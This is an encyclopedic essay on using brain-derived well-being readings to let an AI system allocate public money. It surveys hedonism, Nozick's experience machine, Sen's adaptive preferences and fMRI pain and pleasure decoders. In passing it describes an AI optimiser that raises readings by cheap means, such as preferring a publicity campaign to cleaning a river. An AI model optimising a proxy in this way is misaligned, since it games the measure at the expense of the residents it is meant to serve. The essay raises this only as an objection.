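# Brain Measures of Well-Being as a Basis for AI-Run Social Policy

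## A proposal to allocate resources by measured happiness

Brain-based resource allocation is a proposal for a government to measure people's well-being from their brain activity, put the measurements on one scale, and let an artificial intelligence (AI) system spend public money to make the total as large as possible. The proposal draws on moral philosophy, welfare economics and neuroscience. The idea of maximizing total well-being is much older than AI or the technology for measuring brain activity.

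Suppose a city has ten million euros to spend on either a night bus for late-shift workers or noise barriers along a motorway, and each project would cost the full amount. The city has recorded brain activity from a sample of residents, and a statistical model converts each recording into a score for how good that person feels. An AI system trained on the results of earlier projects predicts how each option would change residents' scores. It predicts that the bus would raise the scores of 2,000 residents by 3 points each, and that the barriers would raise the scores of 10,000 residents by half a point each. The bus would add 6,000 points in total and the barriers 5,000, so the city chooses the bus.

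A real city would more likely use cost-benefit analysis, which adds up what people would pay for each project and compares the sum with the cost. A well-known problem is that a wealthy household can offer more for quiet than a night cleaner can offer for a bus, even if the cleaner would gain more from the bus than the household would from the quiet. The city could instead ask people how happy they are, but their answers are also flawed. *Non-Traditional Measures of Subjective Well-Being and Their Validity*, a review chapter, lists errors of memory, the wish to give a respectable answer, and the tendency to overrate whatever the question has just brought to mind. Taniguchi and Udagawa, in *Are the Japanese "Unhappy"?*, attribute Japan's middling place in the world happiness rankings partly to a modest style of answering. Brain measurements appeal mainly because they seem to depend neither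 on what people can pay nor on how they answer questions.

### From Bentham's calculus to the hedonimeter

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave utilitarianism its classical form, described the arithmetic in 1789. Someone judging an act would add up the pleasures and subtract the pains for each person it affects, weighing each one by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, and by whether more pleasure or more pain tends to follow it. They would then add the balances across everybody. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every decision, and he had no instrument to measure intensity.

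The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth imagined one. In *Mathematical psychics* (1881), Edgeworth asked his readers to grant him "a psychophysical machine, continually registering the height of pleasure experienced by an individual". He called it the hedonimeter. Its index rises and falls from moment to moment and leaves a curve on a moving surface. The height of the curve is the person's pleasure at that instant, and the area between the curve and the zero line is the quantity of happiness over a stretch of time. If $h_i(t)$ stands for the height of person $i$'s curve at time $t$, the total for a society is

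$$H = \sum_i \int h_i(t)\,dt$$

Edgeworth wanted the sum to run over all future time and over every being that can feel, not only over humans.

The curve's unit is the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He argued that all such increases are equal, because if somebody preferred one to another, the preferred one would have to be more pleasant and would then contain at least two noticeable increases. He also held that a just noticeable increase has the same value whoever feels it, which he treated as an axiom, admitting that no proof was to be expected. He did not think this meant that everyone should get an equal share. Some people might have room for far more pleasure than others (he suggested that one poet could hold more than many boors), and the greatest total could then require giving them more.

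In 1871 the *Saturday Review* complained, about the economist William Stanley Jevons, that it means nothing to rate the pleasure of a beefsteak against that of a glass of beer as five to four. Edgeworth replied that mathematics can do a good deal without such figures. Let $P$ be a person's pleasure and $x$ that person's means. If pleasure grows with means ($dP/dx > 0$) but grows more slowly as means increase ($d^2P/dx^2 < 0$), and everyone turns means into pleasure by the same rule, then dividing a fixed sum equally gives the most total pleasure. But to choose between the bus and the barriers by total pleasure, the city needs at least rough magnitudes, because the two projects bring different things to different people, in different numbers.

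The welfare economist Yew-Kwang Ng revived the idea of such an instrument in *Welfare Economics* (2004), calling it a "eudaimonometer". He thought it conceivable that neurology would one day accurately correlate a person's level of happiness with some reaction in the brain, which the instrument could then measure. He guessed that this might happen "several hundred (or a thousand) years from now". He concluded from this possibility that the sum of individual happiness is an objective definition of social welfare, even though the feelings being summed are subjective.

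The Japanese state, through the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), funds a project to find brain indicators of happiness that can be compared between people. JST's *Maximizing well-being and agency on the basis of interpersonal comparison* sets a 2032 milestone for a new method of policy evaluation that would decode pleasure and aspiration from brain activity "like body temperature". In *Realizing a Mentally Rich and Dynamic Society by 2050*, Seiji Kumagai (2026), who directs the research programme that includes the project, set out plans for a model that would build a "digital twin" of each individual from personal data and forecast the effects of policies from these twins together.

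Indirect evidence suggests that no government allocates money by brain readings today. JST's milestone is only to propose a method. Kenji Matsumoto (2024), in the project's annual report of the same title, wrote that governments still judge policies mainly by cost-benefit analysis. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) calls the wider programme unique in the world for building objective indicators from brain and other biological data for use in society. If that is right, nobody else is further along. Governments do use surveys. Japan has named well-being as a policy goal since 2021, and Taniguchi and Udagawa note that some other countries also reflect it in policy. Some economists count policy benefits in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year.

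### Utilities, scales and brain signals

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life, or a moment of it, goes for the one living it. This definition leaves open what makes a life go well. Hedonic tone is a narrower concept, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels at a given moment. A hot shower after a cold ride home has a positive hedonic tone, and a toothache has a negative one. The height of Edgeworth's curve represents hedonic tone.

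Economists have used "utility" to mean both satisfaction and preference, which has caused a lot of confusion. Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain someone feels while living through an outcome. Decision utility is the weight they give that outcome when choosing. If a resident keeps paying forty euros a month for a gym she has visited twice and hated both times, the gym has high decision utility for her but low experienced utility. Cost-benefit analysis uses decision utility, whereas the hedonimeter would record experienced utility.

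On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Places in a race are ordinal, because the winner takes first place whether the margin is a second or an hour. On a cardinal scale, the sizes of differences also have meaning. Temperature in Celsius is cardinal, because a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 15, even after both are converted to Fahrenheit.

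Any scheme that adds up gains depends on this distinction. Suppose the night bus would raise Ana from 2 to 4 on a happiness scale, while the noise barriers would raise Ben from 7 to 8. Ana gains 2 points and Ben gains 1, so the bus produces the larger gain. If the scale is only ordinal, however, any other numbers in the same order are equally valid, so the city could square every score. Ana then goes from 4 to 16, a gain of 12, and Ben goes from 49 to 64, a gain of 15. The barriers now produce the larger gain, even though nothing about Ana or Ben has changed.

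A cardinal scale for each person solves that problem but leaves another. One of Ben's points might represent three times as much welfare as one of Ana's, in which case his one point would outweigh her two. To rule this out, the city needs an interpersonal comparison, which is a judgement that one person's welfare, or gain in welfare, is greater than another's.

Researchers mostly use four kinds of brain recording, which differ in what they measure and who they can be used on.

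| Method | What it records | Where and when it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer the activity of neurons | Locates activity to within a few millimetres, but the blood response takes several seconds |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltage at the scalp, which large groups of neurons produce when they act together | Follows changes within milliseconds, but the skull blurs their location |
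| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | The faint magnetic fields around the head that come from electrical currents in neurons | As fast as EEG, usually with better location; needs shielding from outside magnetic fields |
| Implanted electrodes | Voltage in a patch of brain tissue, or the firing of single neurons | The most precise, but only where a surgeon has placed an electrode |

An fMRI scan therefore measures changes in the blood, and each small cube of the image averages over a very large number of neurons. Implanted electrodes avoid that averaging, but they require surgery, so human recordings come almost entirely from patients who have the electrodes for medical reasons. Matsumoto describes work of this kind with people who have epilepsy. A team at the California Institute of Technology analysed single-neuron recordings from 17 people as they made decisions for rewards. It plans to show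 people the same stimuli while recording with implanted electrodes and with MEG, to compare the signals directly. Implanting electrodes would be impractical for a city that wanted to measure its bus passengers. Conventional MEG is also inconvenient, because it requires a person to keep their head still under a rigid helmet, but Kumagai reports that his programme installed a newer type in June 2026 that lets people move about or talk to each other during the recording.

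All four methods measure physical signals, which researchers must then link to feelings. They do this with a decoder, a statistical model that predicts a mental state from brain activity. For example, they might apply heat to volunteers' arms inside a scanner, ask for a pain rating each time, and train the model to match patterns of activity to ratings. The decoder can then predict a numerical pain rating from a new scan alone. Below, "reading" means the number that a brain measurement yields for one individual at one time.

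A reading of 60 is not yet an amount of welfare, any more than the length of a mercury column is yet a temperature. The rule that converts an individual's reading into an amount of welfare is the calibration function. Write $r_i$ for the reading of resident $i$ and $f_i$ for that resident's calibration function. The gain from a project $p$ is then

$$G(p) = \sum_i \left[ f_i(r_i^{p}) - f_i(r_i^{0}) \right]$$

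where $r_i^{p}$ is the reading that the AI system predicts with the project and $r_i^{0}$ the one it predicts without. The city in the example took a shortcut. It treated one point on the reading as one unit of welfare, for everybody and at every level.

The last term, "objective function", comes from computing and means the quantity that an optimising system is built to make as large as possible. A route planner with speed as its objective function will pick an ugly road over a beautiful one to save a minute, because beauty is not part of the quantity it maximises. In the city, the objective function is the predicted total of the readings. Fairness between districts, or a promise the mayor made last year, can affect the choice only by changing somebody's reading.

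### The argument in seven premises

Laid out in steps, the case for handing the budget to such a system has seven premises.

1. The welfare that policy should promote is, or closely tracks, a mental state. What the night bus does for a cleaner matters because of how her life feels to her, or at least it never comes far apart from that.

2. That state can be read from one brain. Given a recording from the cleaner, a decoder can tell how she is doing, and its reading follows that state and not something that merely happens alongside it, such as alertness or effort.

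3. The reading can be turned into amounts. There is a calibration function for her that makes the scale cardinal, so that the city can say not only that she is better off with the bus but by how much.

4. The amounts are comparable between individuals, including animals. A unit of welfare for the cleaner is the same quantity as a unit for a man who lives beside the motorway. If the barriers would also quieten a field of cows, the cows' gains belong on the same scale. The Japanese project rests on the human half of this premise: according to JST's *Progress Report*, nobody can build a satisfactory index of how good a policy is for a whole society without some method for comparing different people's happiness.

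5. Allocation should follow an aggregate of those amounts. The simplest aggregate is the plain sum, as in Bentham and Edgeworth, but the premise also allows others, for instance a sum that gives extra weight to gains for the worst off. Whatever the formula, the project with the highest score should get the money.

6. An AI maximising the reading would raise welfare. The first four premises could all be true of readings from people whose readings nobody is trying to push up. This one adds that the link between reading and welfare survives once a powerful system is choosing policies, year after year, for their effect on the reading.

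7. A state may collect and use the readings. It has the right to record brain activity from its residents, or from enough of them, under whatever conditions of consent apply, and to decide by the results who gets a bus and who gets a quiet bedroom.

The city ought to hand its ten million euros to the AI system if all seven premises are true. The argument fails if any one of them is false, though the city might still have another good reason to run the night bus.

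## Which kinds of well-being a brain scan could measure

The first premise is that the welfare that policy should promote is a mental state, or closely tracks one. To separate this premise from questions of engineering, suppose the city owns a perfect scanner that shows everything in a resident's mind at every moment, including what she feels, wants and believes. If this scanner would still miss part of what makes her life go well, the premise has a problem that better technology cannot fix.

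### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, which Roberto Fumagalli calls mental-state, preference-satisfaction and objective-list theories in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025). He notes that many writers speak of desires rather than preferences.

According to hedonism, the best-known mental-state theory, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, and everything else matters to welfare only by affecting these two. Bentham and Edgeworth both held this view. If they were right, a perfect scanner would measure all of a person's welfare, because how well her life had gone would depend only on the pleasure and pain she had felt over her lifetime.

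Hedonism about well-being is a stronger claim than hedonism about happiness. In *Reviving Hedonism*, Fanciullo (2020) defends the view that only enjoyable experiences make up a person's happiness, each counting for more the more intense it is and the longer it lasts. He then argues that this view must be amended to be an equally plausible theory of well-being. Even if a scanner could measure happiness perfectly, it would still be an open question whether well-being consists only of happiness.

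According to desire theories, a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. The desired thing has to happen, but she does not have to feel anything when it does. Suppose the night cleaner has lost touch with her brother and badly wants him to have recovered from an illness. He has recovered, and nobody has told her. On a simple desire theory her life is going better than if he had died, yet her brain is in exactly the same state either way. The scanner would capture the desire, its strength, and her belief about whether it has come true. To learn whether it has in fact come true, the city would have to look at the brother. (Wanting is also separate in the brain from liking, so the strength of her desire would not show how much she would enjoy the reunion.)

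The simple version has a problem that Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller meets a sick stranger and hopes he will recover. The stranger recovers years later, but the traveller never hears of him again. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes the traveller's life go better. Many desire theorists therefore count only desires about one's own life, which excludes the desire about the stranger and perhaps the one about the brother. But the cleaner's desire for a faithful husband is about her own life, so it still counts, and an affair she never discovers frustrates it without changing anything in her brain.

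Chris Heathwood went further in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006). On his version, a person's well-being depends on whether she believes that she is getting what she wants, and he argued that the most plausible desire theory and the most plausible hedonism are the same theory. On this view, the perfect scanner would again measure all of her well-being. But the view also implies that the hidden affair does the cleaner no harm, whereas many people were drawn to desire theories because those theories count such things as harmful.

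Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and freedom, and nearly all include pleasure. The scanner would measure pleasure but only parts of the other items. It would show that the cleaner feels affection for a friend, but not whether the friend cares about her. It would also show that she is certain her savings are safe, but not whether she knows it, because knowledge requires a true belief and her brain could be in the same state if the belief were false.

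Life satisfaction, the quantity behind the WELLBY, is a judgement about one's life as a whole, so it does not fit neatly into any of the three families. It can also differ from momentary feeling. A junior doctor may be tired and anxious most of the week and still rate her life at 8 out of 10 because she is becoming what she always wanted to be. A man with easy, pleasant days may rate his at 4 because he thinks he has wasted them. Hedonic tone would therefore be a poor substitute for life satisfaction. The perfect scanner could detect the judgement itself, but only once the person had made one, and most people rarely assess their whole lives unless asked. The city would have to ask people the survey question in the scanner, and although the scan might catch a polite or dishonest answer, it would still be measuring a response to a survey question.

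### The experience machine

Robert Nozick gave the standard objection to hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could stimulate a person's brain to give her any experience she chose in advance, such as that of writing a great novel or making a friend. While connected, she would float in a tank without knowing it. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse to plug in for life. He suggested that we want to do certain things and not only to have the experience of doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not make.

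The argument against hedonism assumes that life in the experience machine would feel at least as good as life outside but would still be worse for the person living it. If both premises are true, something besides experience matters to welfare. A perfect brain scanner would miss it and give the woman in the tank an excellent score.

Cities face smaller versions of the same choice when they set their budgets. Suppose a city could either clean up a polluted river or run a publicity campaign that convinces everyone the river is already clean. Suppose also that nobody swims in it, the pollution harms nobody's health, and residents would feel equally pleased either way. Brain scans would give the same readings in both cases, and the campaign would cost less.

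One hedonist reply is that refusing to plug into Nozick's experience machine shows what people want, which may differ from what is good for them. A father might refuse because his children need him, giving up some of his own welfare for theirs. Nozick tried to block this reply by stipulating that other people could plug in too, but readers may find it hard to set such loyalties aside.

Another reply is that people prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in an experience machine and could now leave it. When he gave no details about life outside, 46 percent chose to stay. The figure was 87 percent among those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and 50 percent among those told that they were really millionaire artists living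 in Monaco. If contact with reality mattered more to people than anything else, nearly all of the first group should have left. The experiment suggests that much of people's usual refusal to enter the machine comes from attachment to their present life. It does not show that people care only about experience, because about half of the students who knew nothing about the life outside still chose it over the one they knew.

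Other examples do not ask anyone to switch, so attachment to the status quo cannot explain people's judgments about them. Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies content, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when his wife was unfaithful and the others were only pretending. Most people judge that a man who had exactly the same experiences, but was right about all of it, had the better life. A committed hedonist will say that the second life only looks better to people who know about the deception, and that the businessman himself lost nothing. This position is consistent, and no experiment could refute it. But a government that adopted it would have to accept that the publicity campaign is as good for residents as the clean river.

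### Contentment in deprivation

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised a different problem, one more likely to arise in an actual budget. People who live with hardship for long enough often stop hoping for more and learn to take pleasure in small things. Sen's examples include landless labourers, the long-term unemployed and wives whose husbands dominate them. If such a person feels content, a measure based on feeling will show her doing well, even though she may be hungry, illiterate or afraid to leave the house.

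In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen described a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, although widows in Bengal were an especially deprived group. Sen concluded that people's own perceptions can badly misrepresent how they are doing.

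The survey has two possible explanations, and brain measurements would help with only one of them. The widows may have felt unwell and not said so, perhaps because nobody had ever treated their complaints as important. Brain measurements would then improve on the reports, since they would show the discomfort that the women did not mention. Or the widows may really have stopped minding. Even a perfect scanner would then record that they did not mind, and the objection would apply to it in full.

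Hedonists say that the second kind of case is rarer than it looks. Hunger and untreated illness still hurt when people do not complain, and someone who has accepted her situation may still feel much less pleasure than she would if it improved. In that case, hedonists would not recommend leaving her where she is, because they judge each available policy by how she would feel under it. Deprivation also shortens lives, which leaves less time for pleasure.

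They can add that adaptation is often a real improvement. Someone who loses the use of his legs may be miserable for a year and then build a life he enjoys. Healthy people who imagine his situation tend to picture the miserable year. If he feels well and says so, it would be presumptuous to insist that he is badly off, and his brain scan might be better evidence of how he feels than their guesses.

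These replies work when help would make people feel better, but a difficulty remains when it would do so only slightly or not at all. Suppose that 1,000 people in one district have lived without adequate heating for decades and hardly mind it any more. Repairs would raise their readings by 0.2 points each. In another district, 1,000 people with warm homes are upset about an ugly square, and a new fountain would raise their readings by 0.5 points each. If both projects cost the same, a policy that maximizes total readings would choose the fountain, which adds 500 points rather than 200. A consistent hedonist would accept this choice unless the cold has effects that the comparison left out. Sen would put the heating first, because he would judge the districts by people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

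Desire theories have trouble here too, because people can stop wanting things, as well as stop minding their absence. That is one reason to count only informed preferences, meaning those a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. The perfect scanner would be of limited use for measuring these, since a preference the cleaner would form only after learning more is not yet in her brain.

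### Whether economists need brain data at all

All of this assumes that a government should care about something beyond people's choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, two economic theorists, deny that economics needs anything more than choices. They made their case in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), later a chapter in an Oxford handbook, and returned to the subject in *Welfare without Happiness*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2007.

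Noah Smith (2015) quotes their essay at length in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on*. The essay makes two arguments, the first about testing theories. Economic data consist of choices, so a theory's testable content is what it predicts people will choose. If brain research suggests a theory that predicts new choices, economists can test it by watching what people choose, and they no longer need the brain evidence once they have the predictions. If the theory predicts no new choices, it adds nothing they can test.

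The second argument is about welfare economics, which Gul and Pesendorfer say normally takes people's preferences as given and assesses how well institutions serve them. Neuroeconomics, the study of economic decisions through the brain, would replace preferences with a criterion such as happiness. They call this "a form of social activism" because it amounts to recommending that a person change her preferences or that someone in authority intervene on her behalf.

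The first argument could be entirely correct without helping or harming the city's plan, because the city wants to know whether the cleaner is better off, and the argument concerns only how to predict behaviour. It is also open to doubt on its own ground. Smith gives an example from finance. The standard equation for the price of an asset is

$$p = E[mx]$$

where $p$ is the price, $m$ depends on investors' utility, $x$ depends on what they expect the asset to pay, and $E$ stands for an average over possible futures. If the price moves, price data alone cannot show whether utility or expectations changed. Something similar could happen with the bus. If the cleaner never takes it, she may dislike buses, or she may wrongly believe that this one is unsafe, and her choice is the same in both cases. Schipper, in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues more generally that standard economics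 has content which no choice procedure could reveal, and that it already uses evidence of other kinds.

The second argument depends on an assumption about what welfare is. Slides from a talk on the pair's work, *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, describe the economist's notion of welfare as a definition rather than a theory, so evidence cannot disprove it and critics can only offer another definition. That is true, so no brain scan could prove Gul and Pesendorfer wrong, but it also means that their definition needs a defence. By the choice standard, the woman who keeps paying for a gym she hates is better off with her membership, and most people would want a reason to call that welfare.

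Smith objects that choosing any welfare standard, including the traditional one, is a moral decision. He points out that an economist who relies on choices still has to decide whether to add up everyone's utility equally or look only at the worst-off person. An anonymous commenter replied that this question is about combining people's welfare, which is separate from assessing one person's. The commenter was right about the example, but Smith's conclusion also holds for a single person, because identifying her welfare with her choices is no more neutral than identifying it with her pleasure.

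The choice standard also has problems when the act of choosing itself affects people's emotions. A man who gives ten euros to a collector at his door may be glad to help, or he may give to avoid the guilt of refusing and wish that nobody had knocked. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, argue that the standard approach faces fundamental difficulties when guilt, pride or anxiety affects welfare directly. They propose describing what people consume by the sensations it produces, and combining evidence from choices with measures of subjective well-being.

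Gul and Pesendorfer's position survives as a warning about authority. If a reading indicates that the cleaner would be better off without something she keeps choosing, somebody has to decide whether to follow the reading or her choice. Their scepticism about the usefulness of brain research has also held up fairly well. Smith rejected the logic of both arguments, but in 2015 he could not think of an example where neuroscience had contributed much to economics.

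Jamison (2008), in *Well-Being and Neuroeconomics*, proposed a modest role for brain data. He said neuroscience can inspire economic models, help choose between models that fit the ordinary data equally well, and supplement surveys and other non-choice evidence of how well people are doing. He called it "slightly bizarre" that modern economic theory concerns itself with choices and not with welfare as such. He argued that economics has not always taken this stance and does not need to, and Edgeworth's hedonimeter supports the historical claim.

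Jamison's proposal does not require hedonism. It requires only that welfare is more than choice and that brain activity is evidence about it. An objective-list theorist could accept this, because pleasure is on her list. Many economists could too. *Preferences versus Opportunities* (Fumagalli 2024) finds that most welfare economists treat preference satisfaction either as part of welfare or as an indicator of it, and those who treat it as an indicator could accept a brain reading as another. Objections to hedonism therefore do not defeat this part of Jamison's case. But it gives the city much less than it wants, because it supports using brain readings only to supplement other evidence. If the cleaner rates her life at 7 and her reading is low, the city needs a reason from outside the scan to trust one over the other.

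In *(F)utility Exposed* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2019), Fumagalli rejects the attempt to base decision theory on brain measures of utility. He argues that attempts to develop accurate and reliable measures face severe conceptual and evidential problems, and that even if researchers solved those problems, the measures could not directly inform welfare analysis or policy evaluation. The second claim bears on the first premise because it would hold even for a perfect scanner.

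Even an accurate brain measure of utility can't be used to rank two policies by welfare without a theory of what welfare is, and that theory comes from moral philosophy. A scanner would measure either experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience feels, or decision utility, which is how strongly someone wants an outcome. Experienced utility is the whole of welfare only if hedonism, or something very close to it, is true. Decision utility is not enough even on a desire theory, because welfare then depends on whether the outcome occurs.

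A hedonist can accept this whole argument and still use the scanner, because she already has a theory of well-being. For her, an accurate reading of hedonic tone would inform policy about as directly as a thermometer informs a doctor. Fumagalli's second claim is therefore a stronger objection to people who hope to avoid the philosophical dispute by measuring something than to a government that openly adopts and defends hedonism. The claim also doesn't undermine the modest role Jamison gives brain data, as one source of evidence among several.

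### If hedonic tone is one component of welfare

Hardly anyone in these disputes denies that pleasure and pain matter to welfare. A weaker version of the first premise would say only that hedonic tone is one component of it. Write $h$ for the total change in hedonic tone that a project brings and $o$ for the total change in everything else that makes lives go well, such as knowledge, friendship and getting what one wants. Assume for the moment that both are amounts on one scale. The change in welfare is then

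$$\Delta W = h + o$$

In the original example, the scores of 6,000 for the bus and 5,000 for the barriers were values of $h$ alone. Suppose a school stands beside the motorway and the barriers would help its pupils to learn. If the knowledge they gained were worth more than 1,000 points, and the bus brought no such extra benefit, the barriers would be the better project, but the scanner would still give the bus the higher score.

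The weaker premise would justify using readings to choose between options with the same $o$. For example, a hospital choosing between two anaesthetics with identical medical results should use the one that leaves patients in less distress. The premise would also justify investigating a very bad reading, especially in someone who cannot speak. And it would allow the city to list hedonic tone beside health and education in its appraisals, provided somebody decides how much weight each gets.

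It would not justify making hedonic tone the whole of an AI system's objective function. That would give $o$ a weight of zero, and the system would sacrifice any amount of knowledge or friendship for a slight increase in pleasure, including whatever kinds of pleasure were easiest to produce. In many ordinary projects $h$ and $o$ rise together, since people who sleep better usually feel better and get more done. A defender of the original premise could therefore say that hedonic tone closely tracks welfare even if it is not the whole of it, but it fails to do so in the cases of the river and the unheated homes. A clean river and a successful publicity campaign would produce the same readings, so the system would choose the campaign because it costs less. It would also choose the fountain over the heating, because the fountain produces better readings.

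In *Utility and Happiness*, Kimball and Willis (2023) propose that happiness itself has two parts: elation, a short-lived response to news about how well one's life will go, and baseline mood, which lasts longer and contributes to welfare in the way that health or nutrition does. On this theory, the new night bus would lift the cleaner's mood partly because it was good news, and that part of the lift would fade even though the bus still took her home every night. Scans from the first week would mostly reflect her response to the news. To measure the bus's effect on her baseline mood, the city would have to scan her again after she had got used to it.

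## Reading pleasure and pain from a single brain

A hedonist still needs an instrument that detects pleasure and pain. The second premise is that a decoder can do this without mistaking alertness or effort for pleasure. This is most plausible for changes within one person. The city might scan the cleaner in January, when she walks home, and again in March, when she takes the new bus, and check only whether she feels better in March. Comparing her with a neighbour is harder, partly because differences between people's pain ratings do not match differences in their brain activation, as *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity* found.

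### Building a pain decoder

Researchers train a decoder on recordings and ratings from one group of people, then test it on another group. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, did this in four experiments with 114 healthy volunteers. Later researchers have kept using and testing their decoder.

In the first experiment, 20 people lay in an fMRI scanner while a device heated their left forearms for ten seconds at a time, 12 times at each of four temperatures. The researchers chose the temperatures separately for each person, so that the lowest felt warm and the other three hurt to different degrees. The average temperatures ranged from 41°C to 47°C. After each heating, the volunteers rated the heat on a nine-point scale.

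The model gives a weight to every voxel, as researchers call the small cubes of an fMRI image. The weight is positive if activity there tends to go with more pain and negative if it tends to go with less. Write $a_v$ for the activity in voxel $v$ and $w_v$ for its weight. The reading is then a weighted sum:

$$r = \sum_v w_v a_v$$

Good weights are hard to find because there are far more voxels than people. With so many weights to adjust, a model can match the ratings of 20 volunteers almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting anyone else's. Wager and colleagues reduced this risk by using only regions that earlier research had linked to pain and by combining voxels into a smaller set of patterns before fitting the weights.

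They then fitted the weights to 19 of the 20 people, predicted the remaining person's ratings from the scans alone, and repeated this until each person had been left out once. The predictions were off by about one point on the nine-point scale, and their correlation with the real ratings was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Finally, they fixed the weights and applied them to three new groups.

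The researchers scored the decoder in two ways. First, they counted any reading above a threshold as pain. Sensitivity is the share of painful conditions that the decoder labels painful, and specificity is the share of painless conditions that it labels painless. Second, they compared two scans of the same person and picked the one with the higher reading as the more painful. Guessing would be right half the time.

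| What the decoder had to tell apart | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct when comparing two scans of one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat and warmth (33 people) | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Painful heat and warmth (40 other people) | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| Painful heat and a photo of an ex-partner (the same 40) | 85% | 73% | 95% |
| A photo of an ex-partner and a photo of a friend (the same 40) | 27% | 88% | 56% |

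The right-hand column is closest to the city's question about the cleaner, because its figures compare each person only with herself. Most of those figures are very high, but they come from averages over several trials per person, so a single moment would be harder to read.

The last row is more worrying for the city, because the decoder did little better than chance at telling a photo of an ex-partner from a photo of a friend. All 40 volunteers had recently gone through a breakup and still felt intensely rejected. They rated the ex-partner's photo worse than the friend's by about as much as they rated painful heat worse than warmth. The decoder's weak response is an advantage for a doctor, since a pain test should not react to heartbreak, but a city that used it to measure welfare would barely distinguish a heartbroken resident from a contented one.

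In the fourth experiment, 21 people received remifentanil, a strong opioid painkiller. In one series of trials they knew they were getting the drug, and in another the researchers told them they were not. The decoder's response fell by 53 percent at the highest concentration, and it fell equally in both series. This is good evidence that the readings did not simply follow what people believed about their treatment. In the second experiment, the readings predicted pain ratings even after the researchers allowed for temperature, so the decoder was more than an indirect measure of how hot the skin was.

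It also works, though less well, for other kinds of pain. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* applied it to 18 studies with 15 people each. Six caused pain with heat, pressure or rectal stimulation, and the other twelve involved negative emotions or mental tasks that demanded self-control. Sensitivity was 73 percent and specificity was 92 percent.

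It is unclear whether the decoder follows the intensity of pain or its unpleasantness, which is what matters for hedonic tone. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* points out that the two usually have a correlation above 0.9 and that the original experiments did not separate them. Someone who eats very hot chillies for fun may feel an intense burn and enjoy it, and those experiments do not establish what the decoder would show for her. The same paper reports that deliberately regulating pain changes it through a different brain system from the one through which heat acts. A decoder built on heat could therefore miss some of the relief people get from thinking about their pain differently.

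### Pleasure, mood and life satisfaction

A measure of welfare has to cover more than pain from heat. Čeko, Kragel and Woo (2022), in *Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect*, scanned 55 people during painful heat, painful pressure, unpleasant pictures and unpleasant sounds, and had them rate all four on the same scale. They found a pattern of brain activity that tracked unpleasantness across all four, as well as patterns specific to each. This is encouraging for the city, which would like to use the same decoder for a cold walk home and a noisy bedroom. But the shared pattern covers only unpleasantness, not pleasure.

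In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) scanned 58 people while a tube delivered into their mouths either liquid chocolate or capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies burn. During each fourteen-and-a-half-minute scan, the volunteers continuously rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. Seven brain regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, contained information about both pleasure and pain.

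The researchers built two models from these regions. The valence model predicts where a person is on the line from unpleasant to pleasant. The intensity model predicts only how far the person is from neutral, in either direction. A bad burn and a delicious mouthful of chocolate have opposite valence but could have the same intensity. A city that measured well-being by intensity would give a resident in agony the same score as one in ecstasy, so it needs the valence model.

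Valence was harder to decode than intensity. When the researchers tested the models on 62 new people, the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.16 for intensity and 0.10 for valence. A correlation of 0.10 means the predictions account for about 1 percent of the variation in ratings over the scan. A simpler model that only distinguished capsaicin from chocolate was right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

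The 0.10 is not directly comparable with the pain signature's 0.74, because Wager and colleagues predicted averages over repeated ten-second bursts of heat. The chocolate experiment followed slow changes over many minutes, which is harder but closer to ordinary life. The researchers accepted the weak predictions because they mainly wanted to learn where the brain represents pleasure and pain. They suggest that larger samples would help, as might models based on how activity in different regions rises and falls together. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) had already built a model of that kind to predict the intensity of sustained pain, in *A neuroimaging biomarker for sustained experimental and clinical pain*.

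Implanted electrodes allow researchers to record one person's brain activity for months. In *First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers*, Shirvalkar, Prosky and colleagues (2023) studied four patients whose severe chronic pain had resisted treatment. Three had pain after a stroke and one had pain in a missing limb, according to UCSF's *Has Science Cracked the Code on Chronic Pain?* (2023). The electrodes were in the anterior cingulate cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. For 78 to 184 days, the patients rated their pain at home several times a day and recorded their brain activity each time. The researchers built a separate decoder for each patient.

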